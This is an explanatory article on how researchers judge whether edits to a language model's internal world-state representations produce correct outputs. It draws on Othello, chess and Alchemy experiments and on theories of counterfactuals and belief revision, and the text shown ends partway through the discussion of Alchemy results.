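# Judging whether an edit to a language model's internal world state produced the correct behavior

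## What a state edit is, and why a board game can grade one

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. To do this, it computes many intermediate values, some of which carry information about the situation the text describes, such as which objects are in which box or which pieces stand on which squares. Researchers can edit these values while the model is running, so that it continues as if the situation were different. They do this to find out whether the model uses the information, and sometimes to control its output. Either way, someone has to judge whether the new output is right for the new situation. The rules of a board game determine this, but ordinary prose has no equivalent, so whoever judges an edit there has to build or borrow a standard.

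A world state is the set of facts about a situation that a text describes or implies. Activations are the numbers a model computes for a particular input, whereas its weights are set by training and stay the same for every input. Most language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and pass each token through a stack of layers. At every layer and every position in the text, the model holds a list of activations, and each layer adds its own contribution to the list from the layer below.

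A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many texts for which the fact is known, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier on them. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has a small layer of its own and can detect more complicated patterns. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the information is present in the activations, but the model's later layers might not use it.

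A state edit tests whether they do. The researcher changes the activations during one run so that they represent a different world state, leaves the input text and the weights alone, and lets the rest of the network finish its computation. If the output changes to fit the new state, the representation plays a causal part in the prediction. (Knowledge editing is a separate technique, which makes a lasting change to a model's stored facts, usually in its weights.)

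### Othello-GPT

Later work has mostly followed an experiment by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022). *Emergent World Representations* trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are full at the start. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. The color of one disc can therefore decide whether a player may move on a square some distance away.

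The model was given the squares played so far, in order, and trained to predict the next one. Each of the 60 squares that start empty had its own token. The model was never given the board, the colors of the pieces or the rules. It had eight layers, each producing 512 numbers for every move in the list. One version was trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another on roughly 140,000 championship games between people. The top prediction of the version trained on synthetic games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorizing particular games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues also trained a model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, and its error on ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

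They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The right answers were easy to get, since a short program can replay the moves and print the board. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Nonlinear probes had an error of only 1.7% at the seventh layer, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network stayed above 25%.

The edit reuses the nonlinear probe. Take a partial game whose true board is B, pick one disc, and let B′ be the same board with that disc in the other color. A loss function measures how far the probe's report is from B′. In ordinary training a researcher holds the activations fixed and adjusts the probe until the loss is small. For the edit, Li and colleagues held the probe fixed and adjusted the activations instead:

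x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the list of 512 activations at the latest move, p(x) is the probe's output, L is the loss and α is the step size. The derivative gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step in the opposite direction brings the probe's output closer to B′. This is gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, but here it changes the activations instead of the weights.

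An edit at a single layer tends not to last, because later layers draw on activations from earlier moves in the game, which still reflect the old board. In one example, the probe showed the disc back in its original color one layer after the edit. Li and colleagues therefore edited a chosen layer, let the model compute the next one, edited that too, and repeated this through the last layer. Starting at the fourth layer worked best. Before that, the model has not yet formed a reliable representation of the board. If the edits start too late, the probe shows the new board, but too few layers remain to change the model's predicted moves.

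### Scoring the edit

To grade an edit, a program applies the rules of Othello to the altered board, B′, and lists the N legal moves. The judge then compares this list with the N squares to which the edited model gives the highest probability. A square on the model's list that is illegal on B′ is a false positive, and a legal move missing from the model's list is a false negative. The score for the position is the number of false positives plus the number of false negatives, so zero is perfect.

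Suppose B′ allows eight moves, and seven of the model's top eight are among them. The model's remaining move is a false positive, and the legal move missing from its top eight is a false negative, so the score is 2. Because both lists always have the same length, each illegal move in the model's list means a legal move is missing, which adds 2 to the score.

Li and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 altered boards that a legal game could reach and 1,000 that no legal game could. The average error was 0.12 on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones, or about six and three misplaced moves per hundred boards. They also scored the unedited model against the same altered boards, and its average errors were 2.68 and 2.59. This baseline matters because flipping one disc changed the set of legal moves by only 2.12 squares on average, so most of the correct answer stayed the same. The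 unreachable boards were in principle the harder test, since the model cannot have seen them in training, but the edit worked at least as well on them.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) repeated the test with a simpler edit in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that linear probes do read the board accurately if the labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white. To flip a disc, they added the probe's direction for the new label to the activations at each layer, without gradient descent. The average error was 0.10, against 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc gave an error of 0.02, against 2.73 without an edit.

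A top-N comparison, however, uses only the ranking of moves, so a newly legal move passes if it ranks just above the illegal ones, even if its probability is far too low. The synthetic games allow a stricter test. The program that generated them chose every move at random from the legal ones, so the ideal prediction gives each legal move equal probability and the rest none. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, used this ideal to grade edits to their own Othello model with two measures. The first covers only the squares whose legality the flip changes, and runs from −1 (the prediction fits the old board) to +1 (it fits the new one). Three editing methods scored between +0.81 and +0.83. The second covers the whole prediction and gives the share of the unedited model's error that the edit removes, which was between 62% and 72%. A judge who checks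 only rankings can therefore rate edits of this kind as almost flawless when their probabilities are merely good.

### What the rules supply

An answer key is any procedure that determines which outputs are correct for an edited state. It needs several things that Othello provides, and *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines them formally. The possible states are all the ways of marking 64 squares as white, black or empty. A validation rule takes any of these boards and the player to move, and returns the set of legal moves. An update rule takes a board and a move, and returns the next board.

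The list of states is complete, so "flip this disc and leave the other squares alone" describes exactly one new state. The validation rule applies to every board on the list, whether or not a game could produce it, so even the 1,000 unreachable positions had correct answers. Because both rules are short programs, the check is automatic and two judges cannot disagree about the result. The board before the edit is also known exactly, since, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, a sequence of moves and the fixed rules together determine a unique board at every step.

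All of this depends on knowing which game is being played. Chawla and colleagues trained models on several Othello-like games with different rules, and the same list of moves can lead to different boards and different legal replies depending on the game.

An exact key shows that an error occurred but not where. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* describes a position in which the color of the corner disc A1 has no effect on the legal moves. When Baldwin flipped A1 from white to black, the model gave a low probability to B4, a legal move. The probe's readings showed that the edit had also turned the neighboring square B2 black, because the probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlapped. The model's prediction was consistent with the board it now represented, but wrong for the board Baldwin intended. From the score alone, a judge could not have told whether the edit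 had changed more than intended or the model had misapplied the rules.

The answer key can also contain answers that a model had no occasion to learn. Brodjian and colleagues trained one model on a version of Othello in which trapped discs keep their color. Under those rules every game fills in the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its color. Their probes decoded this board perfectly, but every edit failed, scoring between −0.93 and −0.97 on the scale from −1 to +1. The rules still define the legal moves for a board with a disc of the wrong color, but no game in the training data contains such a disc, and the model can predict perfectly without representing color separately from position. The failing scores therefore reflect what the model could learn from its training data at least as much as the quality of the edits. This problem did not arise in standard Othello,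 where their edits scored about equally well on boards that can occur in a game and boards that cannot.

### Legal moves and good moves

The rules of Othello determine only which moves are legal. For the synthetic version of Othello-GPT, which learned from random legal games, there is nothing else to predict. The championship version learned to predict the moves of human experts. Li and colleagues used their edits to map which discs affected each prediction. In the synthetic model, these were almost exclusively the discs that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other discs mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy. After an edit to the championship model, the rules show whether its top-ranked move is legal, but not whether that move should be ranked first. A program that plays perfectly could not show this either, because human experts do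 not always play the best move.

An edit to a player's preferences can have a known correct result if the experimenter writes those preferences into the data. Baldwin generated games in which each player favored one corner of the board, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. This rule, which has no equivalent for human experts, determines the correct probabilities after a change of player. The edits matched those probabilities poorly. The best of them put the new player's preferred move first but left the old player's preferred move above the other legal moves, and stronger edits made the model give legal and illegal moves similar probabilities.

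Most chess edits have been made to models trained on human games, and researchers have graded these edits only by whether the resulting moves are legal. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two models on 16 million Lichess games. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations to delete it from the model's internal board. He then sampled five moves from the edited model and checked whether they were legal on a real board without the piece. The unedited models made legal moves about 41% of the time by this standard, since they often moved the missing piece. The edited models reached 90.4% and 92.0%. In one example, heat maps of the board showed that deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct.

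Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, also deleted pieces, but they used a chess engine to compute every legal move on the altered board and added up the probability the model gave those moves. They reported 92% success with a well-chosen edit strength, and much worse results outside a narrow range that shifted during the game. A low score in a test like this may mean only that the edit was too strong or too weak.

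Both chess measures are more lenient than the Othello test. Neither penalizes a model for leaving out legal moves, so a model that always played the same legal move would get a perfect score, even if the move were a blunder. This leniency is reasonable for models trained on high-quality games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) explains that such training gives a model no way to tell illegal moves from bad ones, because both are missing from the data. The model may rightly rank a terrible legal move as low as an illegal one, and a top-N comparison would count that as an error.

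Chess notation adds a smaller difficulty for models that read a game one character at a time. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that partway through a move, such as at the "f" in "Nf3", there is no clear true board. An edit can therefore be checked against the true board only at certain points in the text.

Researchers still disagree about how much these models rely on the boards that probes find. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that their internal representations were highly similar, which they regard as stronger evidence for a learned board than probes provide. But they did not edit activations, so their result does not show whether the models use the board to make predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game the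 model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that it has some shortcut. Edits to 1,000 of these late positions still gave an average error of only 0.112.

The strongest challenge comes from chess, where Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models and concluded that in most of them the board read by the probe has no causal role in the next move. They searched for games in which the probe misreads the board and checked whether the model made illegal moves. In the models with the most training data, fewer than one in five of those illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe decoded, so the probe usually had the relevant squares right when the model made an illegal move. But their probes read only the last layer, and in Othello too, edits near the top of the network fail even though a probe can still read the board there. Their finding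 is a good reason to distrust a probe that no one has tested with an edit, but it does not overturn the evidence from edits that worked in the middle layers.

### A paragraph of English

Suppose a language model reads this text: "Anna packed the passports in the blue suitcase and the medicines in the red one. Her brother carried the red suitcase out to the car." A researcher with a probe for where things are edits the activations so that the model represents the passports as being in the red suitcase. This is the same operation as flipping a disc in Othello, and the input still describes the old state, just as the list of moves did. But the researcher has no equivalent of Othello's rules to determine what the model should do after the edit.

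No one has a complete list of the states this text could describe. A state might include where the blue suitcase is now, whether either suitcase has a lock, and what Anna remembers, none of which the text mentions. The instruction to change one fact and leave the rest alone is no longer exact either. If the passports are in the red suitcase, they are presumably also in the car, although the edit did not mention the car. We can't tell whether Anna knows they are there.

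There is also no function that maps the altered state to a set of permitted outputs. Every token that Othello-GPT predicts is a move, and the board position determines whether that move is legal. But the next word after the paragraph about Anna might well be "She" or "Then" wherever the passports are, so the top predictions could be identical before and after a perfect edit. The difference may appear only several sentences later, when someone needs a passport, or it may never appear, because a continuation about something else, such as the weather, fits both states.

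A program can compare two lists of squares, but someone has to read and interpret a passage of prose to decide whether it fits the edited situation. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues suggested generating sentences from a simulated world so that the simulator can still provide the answers. The Alchemy experiment, whose texts describe liquids in beakers, uses this kind of setting. If no simulator produced the text, the judge first has to write down what the edit was supposed to mean.

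## Stating what the edit changes, what must follow and what stays open

Researchers often describe a successful edit by saying that the model now behaves as if P, where P is the new fact. For the passage about Anna, P is "the passports are in the red suitcase." That description is too vague to test, because P is true in many different situations. Anna may have packed the passports there by mistake, or her brother may have moved them later. If the edited model continues with Anna searching the blue suitcase, the continuation fits some of these situations better than others. A judge therefore needs a list of questions, each with either the right answer or a note that several answers are acceptable.

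*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a list is hard to write. It describes twelve open problems with knowledge editing. Several concern what a model should do once it has a new fact, regardless of how a researcher put it there, so they apply to state edits too.

### Why one new fact does not settle the others

If a language model is edited to represent Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some other country. A researcher might check how much probability the edited model gives to "American" as Obama's nationality, but it is unclear what that probability should be. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds and point out that simple edits cause it too. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be many other possible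 homes and little reason to prefer one of them.

Edits that only remove a fact are especially likely to leave the new state unclear. "The passports are not in the blue suitcase" leaves their location unknown, while "the passports are in the red suitcase" gives a new one. Even in Othello, "this square is not black" would be ambiguous, because the square could be white or empty.

The right answer can also depend on what the model already represented. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven," so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. If every raven so far was black and the apple was the last unseen object in the world, the apple proves the claim. If billions of objects remain, it barely supports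 the claim. Two people can therefore see the same apple and reasonably differ in how confident they become. To decide whether an edited model has drawn a bad conclusion, a judge would have to check its relevant background beliefs, for instance with questions or probes. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on knowledge editing that had done this.

Even a full list of those beliefs may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favor, but Bob expects her not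 to. Similarly, probes might find the same facts in two models that should respond differently to the same edit, because the probes do not show which facts depend on which.

Some edits have more consequences than anyone can list. If the moon were made of cheese, the history of the solar system would be different, and it is hard to say whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Hase and colleagues consider this a serious gap because changes to such basic beliefs would be the hardest test of an editing method. A judge can mostly avoid the problem by editing local facts, such as which box an object is in, but an edit with few consequences shows little about how far a change spreads through the model.

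Consequences can also be uncertain. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous changes, but even experts may disagree about the amount. (For their own experiments, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which probability theory supplies the answers.)

Edits also lack the context that people use to interpret a claim. A typical knowledge-editing request consists of an input, such as "The Space Needle is in," and a new output, such as "London." Someone who heard this in conversation could ask whether the tower had moved or whether the speaker meant a copy of it. They would also know who was speaking and whether to trust them.

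Finally, the target fact may be too vague to have clear consequences. One dataset used for knowledge editing includes the statement that half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck, and labels it true. It is unclear whether someone with $20 or $1,000 left at the end of the month counts.

### Looking for the closest situation

Philosophers encountered the same difficulty in studying counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something were the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces it to Nelson Goodman's work in 1947. One example is the sentence "If I had struck this match, it would have lit," said of a match that no one ever strikes. We assume that the match is dry and that there is oxygen in the room, so we have to keep those facts. But we can't keep every fact except the one about striking, because then we would also keep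 the fact that the match did not light. A rule that keeps whatever would still be true if someone struck the match is circular, because it uses one counterfactual to explain another. The instruction to change one fact in a story and leave the rest alone has the same flaw.

The classic attempt at a solution uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is close if it is similar to the actual one. David Lewis proposed that "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in all the closest worlds where A is true. This simple version assumes that some worlds are closest, rather than there being an endless series of ever closer ones.

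A judge can sort questions with Lewis's rule by considering the situations in which P is true but which otherwise differ as little as possible from the story before the edit. A statement must be true after the edit if it is true in all of these closest situations, and must be false if it is true in none. If it is true in only some, the question is open. A consequence is a statement that was true in the original story and is false in every closest situation, or the reverse. An unaffected fact is true in the original story and in every closest situation.

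The difficulty is measuring similarity. In 1973 Lewis relied on the ordinary idea of overall resemblance, and Kit Fine replied with a counterexample. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles at Russia, and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses the button and a short circuit stops the missiles resembles ours much more than a world devastated by war does, so overall resemblance implies that there would have been no war.

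In 1979 Lewis replaced overall resemblance with a ranking:

1. Avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Keep the largest possible region of space and time exactly as it was.
3. Avoid even small violations of the laws of nature.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

This gives the right result for Nixon. Stopping the missiles would require an extra violation of natural law, and the world afterward would still only approximately match ours. The ranking also suggests a sensible approach to stories, keeping what happened before the change and letting later events follow their normal course.

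The ranking does not cover every case. Suppose a friend invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. Most people would agree that if you had bet, you would have won. This judgment assumes the coin would still have landed heads, although the toss came after you declined and the ranking gives little weight to particular facts of this kind. Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such examples.

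Context can also change which world seems closest. W. V. Quine's example was Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. It sounds right that he would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, and catapults if it is about his choice of weapons.

Obama and Trudeau could share a nationality if both were American, which changes Trudeau's nationality, or if both were Canadian, which changes Obama's. Lewis's ranking by similarity gives no obvious reason to prefer either. He did not consider this vagueness a defect in his theory, because he thought counterfactuals were vague in the same way. But a judge who has to mark answers right or wrong must deal with the vagueness. If similarity does not favor either of two situations, the judge should treat the question as open, even if one situation seems more natural.

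### Setting a fact or learning it

Two sentences about the Kennedy assassination show another ambiguity in P. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since someone certainly killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows. In the first, we suppose we have learned that Oswald was not the killer, but we still accept that Kennedy was killed, so someone else must have done it. In the second, we suppose that Oswald's act never happened and ask what would have followed.

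An edit has the same two readings. Under the intervention reading, the judge sets P directly and leaves its causes as they were. This idea comes from causal models, which Judea Pearl and others developed. A causal model consists of variables, equations that specify how some variables depend on others, and the variables' current values. To see what would happen if P were true, the researcher removes every link from P's causes to P, sets P to true, and recalculates only the variables that depend on P.

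Under the belief revision reading, the model learns P, and whatever P makes likely can change too, including its causes. Suppose the passage is "Maria left the office at six. The street was dry, and she walked home." The edit makes the street wet. A simple causal model might look like this:

wet street = rain or street cleaning

slippery street = wet street

open umbrellas = rain

The passage does not mention rain, but a reader would infer from the dry street that it had not rained. Under the intervention reading, the street becomes wet, and therefore slippery, without any cause in the story. It still has not rained, so no one has an umbrella open.

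Under the belief revision reading, the street is also slippery, but the reason to think it had not rained is gone. Rain is now the most likely explanation, so umbrellas are likely too, and the next street is probably also wet. If the edited model writes that Maria opened her umbrella against the rain, that is a reasonable inference under this reading but a mistake under the intervention reading.

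The standard theory of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences. When the person learns P, the new set must contain P and be consistent, unless P is a contradiction, and the person should give up no more than necessary. Equivalently, the person moves to the possible worlds where P is true that are closest to the worlds that fit the old beliefs. AGM therefore has its own version of the similarity problem. It does not determine whether Maria should blame the rain or a street-cleaning truck, because that depends on which of her earlier beliefs she would give up more readily.

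Learning about the world is also different from learning that it has changed. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon used "revision" for taking in new information about an unchanged world, and "update" for bringing beliefs into line with a world that has changed.

Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, gives an example with two rooms, A and B. Each has a light that comes on when something moves in that room and stays on until someone switches it off. A person outside believes that either both lights are on or both are off. If a photograph shows that the light in B is on, and no one has entered either room, the person should conclude that the light in A is on too. If the person instead sees a robot enter B, the light in B must be on, but the light in A could be on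 or off. The target fact, that the light in B is on, is the same in both cases, but the state of the light in A follows only in the photograph case.

Bonanno describes the two cases with the same four possible states and the same initial beliefs. The only difference is which state counts as closest to the one where both lights are off. For revision, it is the state with both lights on, and for update, the state with only B's light on. He argues that revision and update are formally much more similar than researchers usually assume. An earlier paper, *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994), concludes that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. A judge therefore can't simply take the answers from one of these theories. The theories are useful in practice because a judge who applies them must decide which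 facts, apart from P and its effects, are allowed to change.

The Othello experiments implicitly used the intervention reading, since only the flipped disc changed. Under the belief revision reading, a judge would have asked which earlier moves could have given the disc its new color, and those moves might have changed other discs too. For the unreachable boards, no such moves exist. The choice of reading did not matter because legal moves depend only on the current board and the player to move.

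In text, it matters whether the new fact is treated as an intervention in the story or as evidence of what caused it. The judge has to decide this, because an edit that intervenes on the network does not necessarily intervene in the story. The model learned from text in which wet streets usually follow rain, and an edit that makes a street wet does not mark that street as an exception. The model's later layers may therefore infer rain from the edited representation, much as a reader would from the sentence "The street was wet."

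The intervention reading is usually more practical for testing whether a model uses a representation, because it limits the required changes to the effects of P. The belief revision reading suits a researcher who wants the model to absorb a correction. A judge who has no reason to prefer either reading can test the edit on questions for which both require the same answer, such as whether Maria's street is slippery.

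### Circumstances that stay fixed

Even two judges who agree on the intervention reading can disagree about an answer if one of them forgets the circumstances of the original event. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) explains this with a boat that chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it off course. Before the boat sets out, one can ask where it would end up on a different heading, and the best answer is an average over all the currents it might meet. Afterward, one can ask where it would have ended up on that heading in the same current. In Pearl's framework, the answer to this later question is

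s′ = F(s, a′, ε)

where s is the boat's starting state, a′ is the alternative heading, ε is the current that actually occurred, and F is the rule that determines the outcome. The heading changes, while s and ε stay fixed.

The same applies to a story. Suppose the passage is "Snow fell all day across the county. Sam took the northern road and arrived an hour late," and the edit puts Sam on the southern road. The edit does not change the weather, so Sam still drives through snow. A judge who imagines a typical drive on the southern road might forget the snow and expect Sam to be on time.

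If the passage gives no reason for the delay, even perfect statistics about the two roads might leave open when Sam would have arrived. *Counterfactual World Models* proves this for hidden disturbances in general with a short example. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The first action produces the outcome U. The second also produces U in one world, but produces 1 − U in another. In both worlds, each action on its own gives outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no one could tell the worlds apart from records of ordinary outcomes. Yet if the first action produced 0.9, the second would have produced 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other.

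Extra knowledge about how a system works can sometimes settle what the edit leaves open. When the boat's engine and the current act as separate forces, changing the heading has nearly the same effect whatever the current. We can therefore estimate where the boat would have ended up by taking its actual final position and adding the predicted difference between the two headings. In tests on four simulated systems, the model explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes without this correction and 86–96% with it. A judge can treat a story similarly, starting from the events it describes and changing only what depends on P.

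### When the prompt still contains the old fact

After the edit, the sentence that puts the passports in the blue suitcase is still in the prompt. If the edited model continues with "She opened the blue suitcase and took out the passports," the edit may have failed, or it may have worked at first before later layers used the original sentence to restore the old location. Restoring it would be a correct reading of the story, because the text is the only evidence about where the passports are. The output alone does not show which happened.

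The theory of belief revision includes rules for both attitudes. AGM requires that the new beliefs always contain the new information, a requirement called Success. In semi-revision, a person weighs the new information against the old and may reject it. In a version called screened revision, the person accepts new information only if it is consistent with certain core beliefs, which cannot change. A model that returns to the blue suitcase has behaved correctly if the judge treats the statements in the prompt as core beliefs, but has failed if the judge requires Success.

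Hase and colleagues observe that tests of knowledge editing do not distinguish between cases where a model should accept a change and cases where it should resist a false one. They add that language models already reject some, but not all, of the false claims users try to convince them of. Researchers who edit a model's state usually want the model to accept the change, because they are trying to find out what a representation does. They should state this goal, since nothing in the prompt gives the model a reason to prefer the edited fact.

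Some researchers think that language models simulate the authors and characters behind a text and have no beliefs of their own. If so, Hase and colleagues argue, it is unclear which simulated person's beliefs an edit changes. In the passport story, a researcher might have changed where the passports are or only where Anna thinks they are. Anna may search the blue suitcase because she doesn't know the passports have moved, so this continuation is compatible with a successful edit to their location. The judge should state whether P is a fact about the story's world or about a character's beliefs.

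The judge can remove the direct contradiction by giving the new fact a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief revision gives an example that Aravanis (2021) credits to Katsuno and Mendelzon. You know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If you learn that there was a book on the table at that time, you can conclude that there was no magazine, but if you learn that someone has put a book there since, you can't conclude anything about the magazine. Attaching a time to each statement distinguishes the two cases.

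In the example of Anna's luggage, the passports were in the blue suitcase when she packed, and the edit places them in the red one at the end of the text. Both can be true, but no sentence describes the passports being moved, so a model that relies on the text still has good reason to give the old location. The judge should therefore record answers that repeat the old fact separately from other errors. Relying on the prompt may explain why a model answers "the blue suitcase", but it can't explain why a model answers "the garden shed".

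### A specification for one edit

A usable specification must include the target fact, the reading, the moment in the story when the fact holds, and a sorted list of questions. This passage can serve as an example: "The garden door was locked, and only the brass key would open it. The player put the key in the oak chest, beside a silver coin, and closed the lid. A lantern was burning on the table."

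The target fact is that the brass key is in the player's pocket in the story's world, whatever the player believes. The judge chooses the intervention reading, so the edit simply places the key there, and no one has taken it out of the chest. The new fact holds from just after the last sentence. Everything before then stays the same, as does everything afterward that doesn't depend on where the key is. The judge also requires Success, so an answer that puts the key back in the chest is wrong.

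| Question about the story after its last sentence | Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the brass key? | In the chest | In the player's pocket | Must change |
| Is the coin beside the key? | Yes | No | Must change |
| Can the player unlock the garden door without opening the chest? | No | Yes | Must change |
| If the player walks to the table, does the key move too? | No | Yes | Must change |
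| Where did the player put the key earlier? | In the chest | In the chest | Must stay |
| Where is the silver coin? | In the chest | In the chest | Must stay |
| Is the lid of the chest closed? | Yes | Yes | Must stay |
| Is the garden door locked? | Yes | Yes | Must stay |
| Which pocket is the key in? | None | Any of the player's pockets | Open |
| Does the player know where the key is? | Yes | Yes or no | Open |
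| What does the player do next? | Anything that fits | Anything that fits | Open |

Several of these answers depend on the reading. Under the belief revision reading, the edit is new evidence that the key is in the player's pocket, and the most likely explanation is that the player opened the chest again and took the key out. The player might have left the lid open, so the question about the lid would move from "must stay" to "open," and the player would almost certainly know where the key was. If the judge instead treated the new fact as a correction to the passage, so that the key had been in the pocket all along, even the answer about where the player put it earlier would change.

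The question about the player's knowledge takes some judgment under the intervention reading too. The edit doesn't change the player's memory of putting the key in the chest, but the player might feel the key in the pocket. The passage doesn't specify whether the player feels it, so the table allows either answer.

An open question can still have wrong answers. The player may do almost anything next, but a continuation in which the player lifts the lid and takes out the brass key contradicts the target fact. The judge should also decide in advance how a model may express uncertainty. Hase and colleagues note that a language model can divide its probability among several answers or write that it is not sure, and that researchers do not know which of these reflects a given model's actual confidence. For the question about the pocket, a judge could reasonably accept either.

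The table applies only to this edit. If a second edit also jammed the lock on the garden door, the player could no longer open it, even with the key. Counterfactuals generally work this way. A match that would have lit if struck would not have lit if struck in a room without oxygen. So a judge who combines two edits has to work out the answers again instead of merging their tables.

The judge should finish the table before looking at any output. Otherwise it is too easy to excuse a failure, for instance by deciding that the edit didn't settle whether the lid was open once the model has described it as open. For a passage this simple, a program that tracks the key, the coin, the lid and the door could fill in every row except those for questions that stay open.

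## Computing correct continuations in small simulated text worlds

A program could store the facts from the brass key passage as a list, and a researcher could apply the edit by changing the key's location in the list. The program could then determine which sentences may come next, much as the rules of Othello determine the legal moves. After the edit, it would rule out "The player took the brass key out of the chest" and allow "The player unlocked the garden door."

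A simulator is a program that computes the correct continuation. It needs a world small enough to track completely and sentences it can translate into actions. Li, Nye and Andreas used one in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) to grade a state edit, a year before a different group ran the Othello experiment.

### Copying an empty beaker from one text to another

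Their experiment uses Alchemy, a dataset about seven beakers of colored liquid. Each text first lists the contents of every beaker in a fixed form, such as "the first beaker has 1 green, the second beaker has 2 red," and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. A beaker has 210 possible states in this setup, so the seven together have about 18 quadrillion. The simulator doesn't have to list them all, because it updates only the beakers named in each instruction.

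Li, Nye and Andreas fine-tuned two language models, BART and T5, to predict the next instruction. Both models have an encoder, which reads the text and computes activations for each token, and a decoder, which uses those activations to write the output. The encoder processes the whole text at once, so a later instruction can affect the activations for an earlier word. If the last instruction is to drain the second beaker, the activations for the earlier phrase "the second beaker has 2 red" may reflect that the beaker is empty.

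The edit takes advantage of this:

1. Write two texts that list the same beakers. The first text ends by draining all the liquid from beaker 1, and the second ends by draining all the liquid from beaker 2.
2. Run the encoder on both texts.
3. In the activations for the first text, replace those for the description of beaker 2 with the ones from the second text.
4. Have the decoder write the next instruction from this mixture.

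If the edit works, the model should now treat both beakers as empty. Neither text describes that situation, since each drains only one of the two beakers, so the researchers could not take the correct answer from either text. They computed it instead. Let CONT(x) be the set of instructions that make sense after text x. After the first text (x₁), this set excludes any draining, pouring or mixing that involves beaker 1. After the second text (x₂), it excludes the same actions for beaker 2. A correct continuation of the mixture must belong to both sets:

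CONT(x₁) ∩ CONT(x₂)

The answer key is therefore a set of permitted sentences, any of which is correct. Taking the overlap of two sets works here because, under these rules, emptying a beaker only removes options. (Read literally, the rules forbid pouring liquid into an empty beaker, which would be possible in a real laboratory.) It would not work for edits that together create an option neither creates alone. Suppose one text puts the brass key in the player's pocket but leaves the lock jammed, while another repairs the lock but leaves the key out of reach. The player can't unlock the door after either text alone, but could if both changes held. For such edits, a judge has to run the simulator on the combined state.

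### Passing by avoiding the subject

The table gives the percentage of generated instructions that fell within each set.

| Activations given to the decoder | Model | Allowed after both texts | Allowed after the first text | Allowed after the second text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text, no edit | BART | 20.4% | 96.2% | 21.6% |
| First text, no edit | T5 | 37.9% | 93.0% | 40.8% |
| Second text, no edit | BART | 16.1% | 24.1% | 87.7% |
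| Second text, no edit | T5 | 29.1% | 37.9% | 87.2% |
| Mixture | BART | 57.7% | 86.7% | 64.8% |
| Mixture | T5 | 75.4% | 86.8% | 84.5% |

The edit raised the share of correct continuations well above what either text produced alone. But the unedited models also passed in up to 37.9% of cases, even though their input didn't indicate that both beakers were empty. They could pass by writing about another beaker. For example, "Drain 1 from the fifth beaker" is correct whether or not the first two are empty, as long as the fifth contains enough liquid. A model that always wrote about the fifth beaker could therefore get a perfect score without representing the other two.

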